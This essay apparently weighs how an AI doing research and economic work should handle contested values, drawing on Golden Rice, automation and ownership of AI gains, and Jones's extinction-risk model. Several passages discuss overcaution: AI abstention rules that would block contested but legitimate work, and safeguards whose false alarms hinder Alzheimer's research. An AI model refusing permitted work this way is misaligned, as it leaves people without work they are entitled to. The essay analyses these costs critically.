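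Rudner answered this defence by arguing that to settle on a probability of 12% is to accept the claim that the probability is 12%. Douglas's slides are a more convincing example, because somebody had to classify each one before anyone could calculate a probability. Still, an AI could get closer to the ideal than the pathologists did by counting the tumours under both a strict and a loose definition and reporting how much the answer changes. It would have to choose which definitions to try, but a reader could see the choice and ask for another. This works poorly for mirror life, where there are no past cases to count and experts can honestly differ by a factor of a thousand. There the AI would do better to give the range of estimates and the reasons for it than a single figure.

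### Who chooses the questions

Values enter science most openly when someone decides what to study. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue for leaving that decision to people even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They think people should use its answers, but that someone would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers mean for human life.

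Heidari and Mohseni propose two conditions for handing a research task to AI. The scientific community must remain able to understand, defend and challenge the result, and accountable people must still judge which questions matter. Funders, governments and affected communities would set the goals, while researchers would retain authority over methods and interpretation. These roles overlap because of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. If an error could cause serious harm, the public should have a say in how much evidence to require.

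One objection is that an AI that knew human values perfectly would choose better questions than today's funders, who rarely consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They add that people partly form their values by arguing about them, so there may be no finished set of preferences for the AI to learn. Their argument is persuasive for large choices, such as how to divide spending between cancer and malaria. It matters less for the thousands of small choices inside a project, many of which Heidari and Mohseni would let people delegate.

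The more serious objection is that human direction and understanding take time, and people die waiting for cures. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors may use an AI's treatment as soon as trials show it works, while researchers label it "verified" but not yet "understood" and go on studying it. Medicine used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century. In an emergency, a democratic process could let researchers skip the work of understanding. They admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't go towards finding the next one.

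Mathematicians can sometimes understand an AI result within weeks. OpenAI released its preprint on the faster way to multiply matrices on 2 October 2026. On 27 October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka posted *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and other mathematicians found their own proofs. The 111-page proof that nothing faster exists will probably take longer to understand. If AI produces hundreds of such results a month, people will have to choose which ones to understand, and Heidari and Mohseni would start with those whose failure would do the most damage.

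Little would be lost if a value-conservative AI left research priorities to people, since it could still suggest questions and forecast what each might yield. The more likely problem is that only the AI's owner will set those priorities. Yoon and colleagues, all at Anthropic, chose reverse transcriptases as their test case, which was reasonable, but no public body made that choice. An AI that simply works on whatever its owner requests adopts the owner's priorities rather than staying neutral.

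### Spotting the dangerous finding in advance

Nobody has measured what share of research a value-conservative AI could do freely. Anthropic's safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, which pass some requests to another model, give a rough indication. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes a complaint that they hinder work on Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replied that it was working to reduce false alarms and that, in its tests, Fable 5 had handled 95% of cases itself. The share of questions open to a conservative AI is probably above nine in ten, since most of mathematics, astronomy, materials science and ordinary medicine threatens nobody. The share of the benefit could be lower, because work on viruses and bacteria is both unusually valuable and unusually dangerous. For example, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to generate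 new viruses. Scientific American reports that the technique could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, and that some scientists fear its misuse.

These estimates assume the AI can recognise danger when it begins, which people have often failed to do. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or seemed likely to for many years. By the late 1970s it was the basis of codes that armies and banks now depend on. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. No reviewer of the first paper could have weighed Casgevy, the sickle cell treatment, against He Jiankui's edited babies, because the repeats took decades to lead to either.

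Even a very good forecaster would struggle, because dangerous findings are rare. Suppose one project in a thousand leads to something dangerous, and an AI recognises 90% of those at the outset but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 projects:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 |

About 98% of the flagged projects would be harmless, and ten dangerous projects would still go ahead unflagged. If the AI abandoned everything it flagged, it would lose a twentieth of its research. It would lose much less by passing flagged projects to human reviewers, who would have about 5,000 cases to read instead of 100,000.

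Dangers are easier to foresee when they are part of the goal. Anyone trying to build a mirror bacterium knows what they are building and must first go through years of visible steps. When someone finds an attack on encryption, it is immediately clear what the attack could break. Dangers are harder to foresee in work on curiosities like the enzyme system, whose use nobody knows. An AI could let such work begin and check again whenever the findings change what someone could do with them, before it runs the next experiment or publishes the next result.

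By then, however, the AI already has the finding, and others may be close behind. If Mestre is right, a team in Copenhagen saw Anthropic's repeats before Claude did. Withholding a dangerous result protects people only until somebody else finds it, so the delay helps most when people use it to prepare a defence.

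## Golden Rice and the cost of waiting for agreement

Two economists have estimated how much India lost by waiting for Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, a yellow pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors published their work in 2000. By late 2026 almost nobody was eating it, although everyone wants children to get enough vitamin A.

### What the rice is for

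The body needs vitamin A to see in dim light and to fight infection. A child who gets too little may lose night vision, then develop scars on the cornea and go blind. Measles and diarrhoea are also more likely to kill a deficient child. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, report that more than 125 million children under five are deficient, that 250,000 to 500,000 go blind each year, and that more than half of those who go blind die within a year. Pregnant and breastfeeding women are also at risk.

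The problem is worst where people eat little besides rice. People in Southeast Asia get nearly two thirds of their calories from it, according to *Molecular characterization and safety assessment of biofortified provitamin A rice*, and white rice contains no beta-carotene. Rice plants make the pigment in their leaves. In the grain they make only the raw material, a molecule called GGPP, and the genes for the next steps are inactive. Breeders can't solve this by crossing varieties, because no known rice has beta-carotene in the part of the grain that remains after milling. The inventors therefore added the missing steps:

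1. A daffodil gene makes an enzyme that joins two GGPP molecules into phytoene, which is colourless.
2. A bacterial gene makes an enzyme that turns phytoene into lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes.
3. Another enzyme turns lycopene into beta-carotene. The inventors added a daffodil gene for this too, but later versions rely on the plant's own enzyme.

The first version of Golden Rice had less than 2 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram of rice. Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017) recount in *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* that replacing the first daffodil gene with one from maize raised total carotenoids, the group of pigments that includes beta-carotene, to as much as 37 micrograms per gram.

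### From publication to a ban

Most of the later dates below come from a ruling by the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The inventors publish the first version |
| 2002 | Year in which experts had expected the first commercial varieties |
| 2008 | Confined field trials are under way in the Philippines |
| 2013 | Protesters uproot a Philippine field trial |
| February 2017 | PhilRice, the Philippine state rice institute, applies for permits for field trials and food use |
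| 2018 | Regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have accepted the rice as food |
| July 2021 | The Philippines becomes the first country to permit commercial growing |
| April 2024 | The court revokes that permit |

MASIPAG, a network of Philippine farmers and scientists, brought the case in 2022 with Greenpeace and 12 others. The judges held that courts must apply the precautionary principle when there is no full scientific certainty about a crop's environmental effects. They also found that the committee assessing the field trial in Isabela province lacked the required local elected official until PhilRice added one, after regulators had issued the trial permit. An earlier member held an elected village post, but the judges didn't count her because she had signed as president of a federation of rural clubs. They ruled that the trial permit was invalid, and therefore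 the growing permit was too.

PhilRice appealed. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force. No later ruling seems to have been reported. The Philippines does allow some genetically modified crops. Its farmers grow genetically modified maize on 741,000 hectares, and in April 2026 regulators approved a modified rice with extra iron and zinc (ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026)).

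### The objections and the replies

Many opponents worry about who will control the seed. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), Kenneth Cagula of MASIPAG responds to the iron and zinc rice by warning that modified crops owned by corporations will replace traditional seeds and trap small farmers in debt. Supporters of Golden Rice reply that a public institute breeds it and that farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year from it owe no royalties, a rule that *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms* describes. That largely answers the worry about royalties, but Greenpeace has also called the project an industry ploy to help introduce other modified crops.

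The opponents also say that nobody properly asked the farmers. More than 400 people took part in uprooting the trial in 2013, according to Scoop's *Victory Against GM Golden Rice And Bt Eggplant In The Philippines Court*, a statement from the opponents' side. Government lawyers told the court that the councils of both towns that hosted later trials had held public hearings and supported the trials. Researchers have mishandled consent before. Tang and colleagues reported in 2012 that Golden Rice was a good source of vitamin A for Chinese schoolchildren, but the journal retracted the paper in 2015 because the researchers couldn't document that every family had seen the full consent form.

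The petitioners argue for precaution because scientists have not agreed that Golden Rice is safe. They say approval abroad means little because people there neither grow it nor eat it as a staple. Philippine regulators found Golden Rice as safe as ordinary rice and unlikely to spread its genes far, since rice mostly pollinates itself. Wesseler and Zilberman add that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. If it forbids approving the rice because disaster is possible, it must also forbid withholding the rice, since that could cause harm too.

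Finally, MASIPAG says that children lack nutrients because their families are poor, and that the remedy is better wages and varied farming, not "techno-fixes". Hardly anyone disputes that a varied diet is better than Golden Rice. The reply is that ending poverty takes decades, and a child can go blind in the meantime.

Most of these objections combine a question of fact with a question of value.

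| Objection | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Control of seed | Would farmers pay more or go into debt? | Who should control the seed of a staple food? |
| Consent | What did officials tell the communities? | Who may agree on a farmer's behalf? |
| Precaution | How likely is harm? | How much risk is acceptable, and who must prove safety? |
| Varied diets | How soon could poor families afford them? | Is it right to treat a symptom of poverty before its cause? |
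| Too little vitamin A | How much survives storage and cooking? | None |

Greenpeace raised the last objection in 2005, when it said a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kilograms of the rice a day. That figure assumed the child got no vitamin A from anything else. Varieties tested since then could supply 30% to 50% of the average requirement, according to *Development and characterization of GR2E Golden rice introgression lines*.

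The value questions would remain even if tests settled every fact. More than 100 Nobel laureates have backed Golden Rice, but a sizeable minority of informed people still object, so it counts as contested. As with gene drives, they object to the method and its wider effects, not to the aim. An AI under the narrow abstention rule could develop and distribute Golden Rice, but one under the broad rule could not.

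### The estimate for India

Wesseler and Zilberman chose India because it has so many deficient children. They took their inputs from Stein and colleagues, who had estimated that vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) a year and kills some 71,600 young children. In the more pessimistic of two scenarios, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year, or 9% of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman then compared a programme that began in 2002 with the same programme begun in 2012, discounting later years by 3% a year:

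5.567 million − 4.142 million = 1.425 million DALYs lost

Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million. They call these "life years", but the total also includes years lived with blindness or illness.

They also asked what could explain the Indian government's failure to act. Even if a DALY is worth only $500, the rice would bring net benefits of $2.76 billion. A government that waits anyway must fear some further cost, perhaps to the environment or to its own popularity. The smallest feared cost that would justify waiting is

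N × (r + (1 − q) × h) / (r + h)

Here N is the net benefit, r is the discount rate, q is the chance that the fear proves groundless, and h is the yearly chance of finding out. With q at 0.5 and h at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years, the answer is $1.7 billion.

If the government expects an answer within about a year (h = 1), a feared cost of $1.4 billion is enough for it to wait, because a short wait gives up less. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision. An AI that abstained whenever people disagreed would be open to the same tactic, since many short waits can add up to decades. Its designers could limit this by setting a date after which the AI would consider only new evidence.

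### Was the rice ready?

Both results assume that Indian farmers could have planted Golden Rice in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call this "silly" in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. In *Disembedding grain* (2016), they argue that the main obstacle was breeding the trait into varieties that grow well in the Philippines. According to an article by Stone that Food Revolution Network republished, as late as 2014 the best Philippine versions still yielded less than the same rice without the trait, and nobody had applied for approval to sell them. Stone doesn't oppose the crop on principle, and has said it "deserved a chance to succeed" (WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*).

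Bollinedi and colleagues had worse trouble in India when they crossed one version of Golden Rice with Swarna, a popular local variety. Plants with two copies of the new genes grew to about half the normal height and produced 8 grams of grain each, compared with 23 grams for plants without them. The inserted DNA had landed in the middle of a gene that helps move a growth hormone around the plant. Farmers would not have grown that rice even without opposition from Greenpeace.

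Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) reply in *Golden Rice* that regulation caused much of the technical delay. Because regulators approve each gene insertion separately and each approval is expensive, breeders had to pick one insertion and cross it into one local variety after another. With lighter rules, they could have tried many insertions at once and dropped the bad ones sooner. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many years it would have saved.

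The estimate is therefore more useful as a yearly rate than as a total. If lighter rules would have given India a good variety by 2008, the loss up to 2012 was four years' worth, or about 800,000 DALYs before discounting. If breeding would have taken until 2012 anyway, there was no loss in that decade. The $1.7 billion figure is even less reliable, because a government's failure to approve a crop isn't evidence of its fears when there was no finished crop to approve.

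The Philippine ban is a clearer example of delay caused by objectors. The newer varieties yielded as much as their parent varieties, regulators had approved them, and by December 2026 the ban had lasted more than two and a half years. But the Indian rate can't simply be scaled to the Philippine population, because children with vitamin A deficiency are relatively scarce there, as Stone points out in GMWatch's *Bringing GM Golden Rice down to earth*.

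### Capsules and fortified food

Two older ways of preventing vitamin A deficiency meet little opposition. Health workers can give young children a large dose of vitamin A, which the liver stores, every four to six months. Factories can add the vitamin to cooking oil, sugar or flour. Greenpeace itself recommends both. MASIPAG's complaint about techno-fixes seems to apply to them too, but neither involves farmers' seed.

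In India, capsules cost about $4,300 for each life saved and fortified food about $2,700, according to *A Golden Rice Opportunity* (Lomborg 2013), an article in favour of the rice. A small child's death counts as roughly 30 DALYs after discounting, so these figures come to about $140 and $90 per DALY. Wesseler and Zilberman cite $3 to $19 per DALY for Golden Rice. Saving 204,000 DALYs a year would therefore cost $18 million to $29 million with the older methods and at most $4 million with the rice. If the older methods could reach enough children at those prices, avoiding Golden Rice would cost India an extra $14 million to $28 million a year but would not cause any child to go blind.

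Wesseler and Zilberman object that these methods have existed for many years without ending the deficiency. Capsules require a health worker to find every child repeatedly, and fortified oil doesn't help families that don't buy it. The children still missing out are probably the hardest and most expensive to reach. An AI could help by locating them, planning the visits and finding cheaper ways to fortify what they already eat. It could also improve crops such as sweet potato, in which breeders have raised beta-carotene without genetic engineering.

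The number of deaths that extra vitamin A would prevent is also uncertain. Imdad and colleagues (2017) reviewed the trials and found that vitamin A capsules cut child deaths by about 12%. The largest trial, which Awasthi and colleagues (2013) ran with about a million children in northern India, found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. If the lower figure is right for India today, capsules would do less good than their supporters hope, and the delay to Golden Rice probably caused fewer deaths than Wesseler and Zilberman estimated.

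The yearly loss from leaving Golden Rice out can be written as

forgone value = B × (1 − s) × g

B is the harm the deficiency does now, s is the share of it that the accepted methods could remove, and g is the share of the remainder that Golden Rice would remove. With B at 2.3 million DALYs, s at zero and g at 9%, the loss is the estimate's 204,000 DALYs a year. If capsules and fortified food could remove 70% of the harm, the loss would fall to about 61,000. But the children these methods missed might mostly belong to remote farming families who eat their own rice, and Golden Rice might help those families more than most. If it removed 30% of the remaining harm instead of 9%, the loss would rise back above 200,000.

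Researchers would have to survey which deficient children could get capsules or fortified food, and at what cost, to find s. To find g, they would have to give the rice to families the other methods miss, then check whether those families keep growing and eating it and whether their children's vitamin A levels rise. PhilRice can hardly run such a trial while the ban lasts.

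## Wealth from automated work

Opponents of Golden Rice say that children don't get enough vitamin A because their families are poor. AI could reduce that poverty by doing so much of the world's work that food, housing and transport become cheap. Hardly anyone objects to making these things cheap, but the income from automated work goes to whoever owns the machines, and people disagree sharply about who should own them.

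### How output can double while most people get poorer

When a firm replaces a worker with an AI system, it stops paying a wage and pays the system's owner instead. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes wages down. But the firm's product also gets cheaper, so customers have money left for things that people still make, which pushes wages up. Total wages can therefore move either way:

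wages after ÷ wages before = (output after ÷ output before) × (wages' share after ÷ wages' share before)

Imagine an economy of 100 people that produces $10 million of goods a year. Wages take 60% of this, so each person earns $60,000 in wages. The other $4 million goes to the ten people who own all the machines, land and buildings. Automation then doubles output to $20 million and cuts wages' share to 25%, or $5 million. Each person's wage falls to $50,000, while the owners' income from property rises to $15 million. These amounts are adjusted for prices, so they already allow for cheaper goods.

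| Arrangement | Income of each of the 90 | Income of each of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| After, with the same owners | $50,000 | $1,550,000 |
| After, with a 20% tax on property income, shared equally among all 100 | $80,000 | $1,280,000 |
| After, with everyone owning an equal share | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The machines produce the same amount in the last three rows. An AI that ran them and took no view on ownership would leave 90 people poorer, because the ten already own everything.

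Optimists can reply that past inventions made most people richer without anyone deciding how to share the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. This is good evidence that competition spreads wealth. But throughout that period most adults could sell their labour, usually for a rising wage. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, people without property would have little to spend even if prices were low. The investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he expects AI to shift income dramatically from labour to capital.

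### The effects so far

Call centres are one of the first places to look for such a change. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number never fell year over year between 2009 and 2024, but it has now done so for eight quarters in a row. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but does not prove that chatbots caused it.

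Few of the workers who leave find better-paid work. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, about 11% of those who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Yet the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still adding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

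The effect on total output is also small. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that building data centres has raised output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% if the accompanying stock market boom is included. The direct effect is small because about three quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and exclude the work AI does. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find small effects on jobs and productivity, and note that most firms use AI little or not at all. AI can already do far more than most firms use it for, so these results are a poor guide to the next few years.

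The gains in wealth are much larger and have gone to shareholders. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about 40% of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. The richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of all shares, so the country resembles the invented economy more than one might expect.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

Some proposals would tax the income from AI, and others would give the public a share of the companies. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff recommended a tax on firms that replace workers with machines, along with a 32-hour working week. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains, corporate income and perhaps "automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). It also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy on behalf of every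 citizen. OpenAI admitted that the gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI" (The Decoder).

Sanders went further in June 2026 with a bill to put half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales into public ownership. The companies would hand over stock rather than cash, and a seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful (Newsday). Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% dividend, enough to send every American about $1,000 a year (Fortune, 2026).

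That dividend would total $350 billion, or roughly 1% of American output, whereas the tax in the invented economy transfers 15% of output. So unless the companies became far more profitable, even this bill would do little for someone who lost their entire wage. The $7 trillion also depends on share prices, which could fall.

Opponents of the bill cite the rights of existing shareholders, the danger of scaring off investment, and doubts about how many jobs AI will destroy, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The last two are mostly questions of fact, but the objection about shareholders' rights would remain whatever the facts turned out to be. Others worry about the commission, which the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes as having sweeping influence. But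 the idea of a public stake has some support on the right. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance says President Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies.

In the survey behind the headline figure in Stanciuc's article, the polling firm Verasight found that 69% of 1,690 American adults supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support for such ideas may weaken once people hear the other side. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a larger survey covering 79 economic policies. People read a short argument for and against a policy, then had to choose a side. Sixty-one of the policies still had more supporters than opponents. Measures on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxes, income support or ownership.

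The twelve most popular policies each led by at least 40 percentage points. Everybody had to choose, so a 40-point lead means 70% were in favour and 30% against. If a policy counts as contested when a sizeable informed minority opposes it, even some of the most popular ways of sharing the gains are contested, though some opponents may have been thinking only about cost.

### Could everyone be compensated?

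A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If AI produces enough, governments could tax some of the gains and compensate everyone who loses, and then nobody would have a reason to object. In the invented economy, for example, the 20% tax leaves each of the 90 with $20,000 more than before automation and each of the ten with nearly three times as much. A tax of just under 7% would have replaced the lost wages.

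The ten may still object, because the tax leaves each of them $270,000 worse off than they would be without it (the second row of the table), though $820,000 better off than before automation (the first row). Someone who thinks the owners are entitled to whatever their machines earn will measure from the second row and call the result a loss, while someone who thinks the machines rest on knowledge that everybody helped to create will measure from the first and call it a fair share.

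Compensation also tends to leave some people worse off. Automation rarely spreads its losses equally, so equal payments rarely match them. Suppose the $1 million fall in wages came from about 17 people losing their jobs while everyone else kept their old pay. Each of the 17 would have lost $60,000 and would get back $30,000. A government could pay them more, but it would first have to distinguish them from people who lost their jobs for other reasons, such as a recession or a bad manager. It would also have to identify graduates who would have been hired if not for automation.

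Trade with China gave the United States a chance to compensate people on a large scale. Economists had expected the country as a whole to gain from that trade, and it may have. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, government payments rose by only a small part of the lost earnings. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued in 1939 that a change can count as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. The row in which 90 people get poorer passes that test.

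National borders make full compensation even harder. If an American firm replaces a call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the savings go to the firm and its customers, and Sanders's fund would pay dividends only to Americans. No government has both the power to tax those who gain and a duty to the workers who lose their jobs.

The narrow abstention rule would let an AI automate all this work, because few people object to making goods with less labour. The broad rule would make it hard to automate even a call centre. As with scarce drugs, a sensible version would let the AI produce the wealth and leave governments to decide how to share it, but here it matters which happens first. Ordinary people have some power over those who run the economy because workers can strike and governments need wages to tax. That power weakens as machines take over the work. If a country waits until the wealth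 arrives to decide how to share it, the owners may by then be powerful enough to refuse. An AI could help without taking a side by publishing forecasts, before each large project begins, of who would lose from it.

### Goods that stay scarce

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which an economy can keep producing, from *positional goods*, whose value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. Some positional goods are scarce because they depend on status, and only one person in ten can be in the top tenth. Others, such as a house on a quiet beach near a city, are physically scarce. Hirsch compared the competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

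Suppose a town has 100 houses by the sea and 1,000 families who want one. If every family's income doubles, the families bid against each other, the price roughly doubles, and 900 families still live inland. If only the richest families' incomes rise, they can buy second homes by the sea, and some families whose pay hasn't changed will have to move because they can no longer afford to live there.

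This makes a true Pareto improvement harder to reach than it appears from the table. A government could replace every dollar of lost wages and still leave people worse off, because they would be bidding for housing against owners with three times as much money. A family that can no longer afford its home town has suffered a material loss. Part of the remaining harm can be dismissed as envy, and a rule that gave every envious person a veto would forbid almost any success.

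Abundance can ease some of these shortages. Faster transport brings more beaches within reach of a city, and cheap construction makes more towns pleasant to live in. People can also compete in many fields, so someone who will never be rich may be the best fiddler in the county. But only a few people can be at the top of any one field, however much wealth grows.

### What extra income is worth

Studies of happiness consistently show that money helps, and that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. As a rough rule, life satisfaction rises by a similar amount each time income doubles, so an extra $10,000 raises satisfaction far more for someone earning $10,000 than for someone earning $200,000. Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that everyday mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers revised this in 2023, finding that most people's mood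 kept improving well beyond that level and flattened out only among the unhappiest fifth or so. Richer people might be happier for reasons other than money, so lottery winners allow a fairer test. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that large prizes in Sweden raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade.

Under the doubling rule, if the invented economy has the same owners and no tax, each of the 90 loses about a quarter of a doubling and each of the ten gains one and three quarters. The average over all 100 people is slightly below zero, so twice the output brings no overall benefit. With the 20% tax, the average gain is about half a doubling. Whether there is any overall benefit therefore depends on how the gains are divided.

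The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used a similar idea to ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for what AI could give them. He published the final version in 2024. Jones measures the welfare of one year of life as

u = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with the American average set at 1. The number γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which fits what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If γ is 2, then ū is 7 and the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. An average American's year scores 6. On these assumptions, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7, an improvement of one sixth.

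In the main version of the model, launching the AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. If people survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year instead of 2% or becomes infinite immediately. Jones then considers cases in which AI also cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
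|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption is worth about the same, and people should accept a large risk of extinction for more of it. Jones finds that result unappealing, and economists more often use higher values. With γ at 2 or 3, growth justifies only a small risk, and even infinite growth justifies little more. Longer life justifies a far larger risk because, as Jones puts it, mortality and extinction are "in the same units".

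The table also implies how large the benefits are. With γ at 2, fast growth alone is worth a 4.9% risk of extinction, so it must raise total welfare by about 5% if all goes well. Fast growth and longer lives together are worth a 29% risk, so they must raise it by about 41%. Growth alone therefore supplies about an eighth of the combined gain, and the rest depends on people living very much longer. The risk of death in Jones's model doesn't rise with age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real people age, so halving every risk of death would add only about eight years to their lives. An AI that made everyone rich but declined to slow ageing would therefore miss most of the benefit in the model.

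The model gives everyone the same consumption, so it doesn't show who would benefit most from more wealth. By its formula, someone who lives on a quarter of the American average scores 3, and doubling their consumption raises the score to 5. That is an improvement of two thirds, compared with 8% for the average American. The formula is unreliable for the very poor, because it gives anyone below a seventh of the American average a negative score, which implies that they would be better off dead. Few of them would agree. Still, the formula supports the common-sense view that abundance is worth most to people who now have least, and they are also the least likely to own any of the machines.

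Jones doesn't offer his figures as a reason to accept a large risk of extinction. He leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, and he treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would dispute.

### Work, meaning and community

Some people think abundance would be bad for us even if everybody got a fair share, because a dividend would replace a job's pay but not its routine, its colleagues or the knowledge of being useful. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed around 1930. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging them. However, they were also very poor and living through a depression.

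Later evidence suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from shame. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed unemployed Germans who reached retirement. They had no job before or after, so their days hardly changed, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives once they could call themselves retired. If nobody were expected to have a job, being without one might hurt much less. But retired people can look back on decades of work, and no society has yet raised a generation that never expected to work.

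In 2025, two AI alignment researchers who describe their outlook as conservative made a broader version of this objection. They argue that most visions of a good future with AI treat every limit and disagreement as a fault to remove. In their view, people learn discipline and loyalty by putting up with things they would rather avoid, and a child whose parents won't let her stay out late learns that they care where she is. If machines adapted the world to each person's wishes, nobody would need to compromise, and communities would lose what holds them together. The researchers want AI to help communities keep their customs and manage their quarrels without settling the quarrels for them.

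A value-conservative AI would already do some of this, because it leaves disputes over values to people. It would still weaken communities whose members depend on each other for practical help. Neighbours who once had to repair a roof together can ask a machine to do it instead, and each household's choice is reasonable. Neither abstention rule would probably prevent these choices, because nobody has objected to roof repair.

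One reply is that people can choose difficulty for themselves. They already choose to run marathons and learn the violin, and a richer society would give more people time to do so. Parents could still set rules for their children. This answers the worry about discipline better than the worry about usefulness, because nobody else depends on a runner finishing a marathon. Raising children and looking after friends would still matter to others, and people might have more time for both, but many people are needed by strangers mainly through their jobs.

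Other critics doubt that communities could keep their old ways at all, since groups that refuse to adapt would lose resources to groups that adapt. Whether this happens depends partly on who owns the land and the machines. A village that wants to go on farming by hand needs land, and people who got rich from automation could outbid it. If the villagers already own the land, or receive a large enough share of the income from the machines, they can afford to go on farming however little their crops are worth.

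## The best possible long-run future

Suppose AI makes everyone rich, cures malaria and cancer, and leaves villagers free to go on farming by hand. Most people would be delighted, but Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025) that a society like this could still miss most of the value within its reach. If they are right, a value-conservative AI might give people nearly everything they ask of the future but achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

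### A utopia by common-sense standards

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many cultures to choose from. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering the world, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital beings suffer very little.

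To measure how good this is, they set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They score other futures with a version of the standard gamble, which health economists use to rate illnesses. For example, a future is worth 0.8 if having it for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction.

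If a 50–50 gamble between one future and extinction is better than a guarantee of a second future, the first future is more than twice as good as the second. A future worth more than 0.5 counts as "mostly great".

By this test, it is hard to believe that common-sense utopia falls short of mostly great. If it did, a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be a better prospect than a guarantee of a hundred billion wonderful lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitively obvious that the coin toss is better. They add that even if it is, choosing it could be wrong because it gambles with other people's lives.

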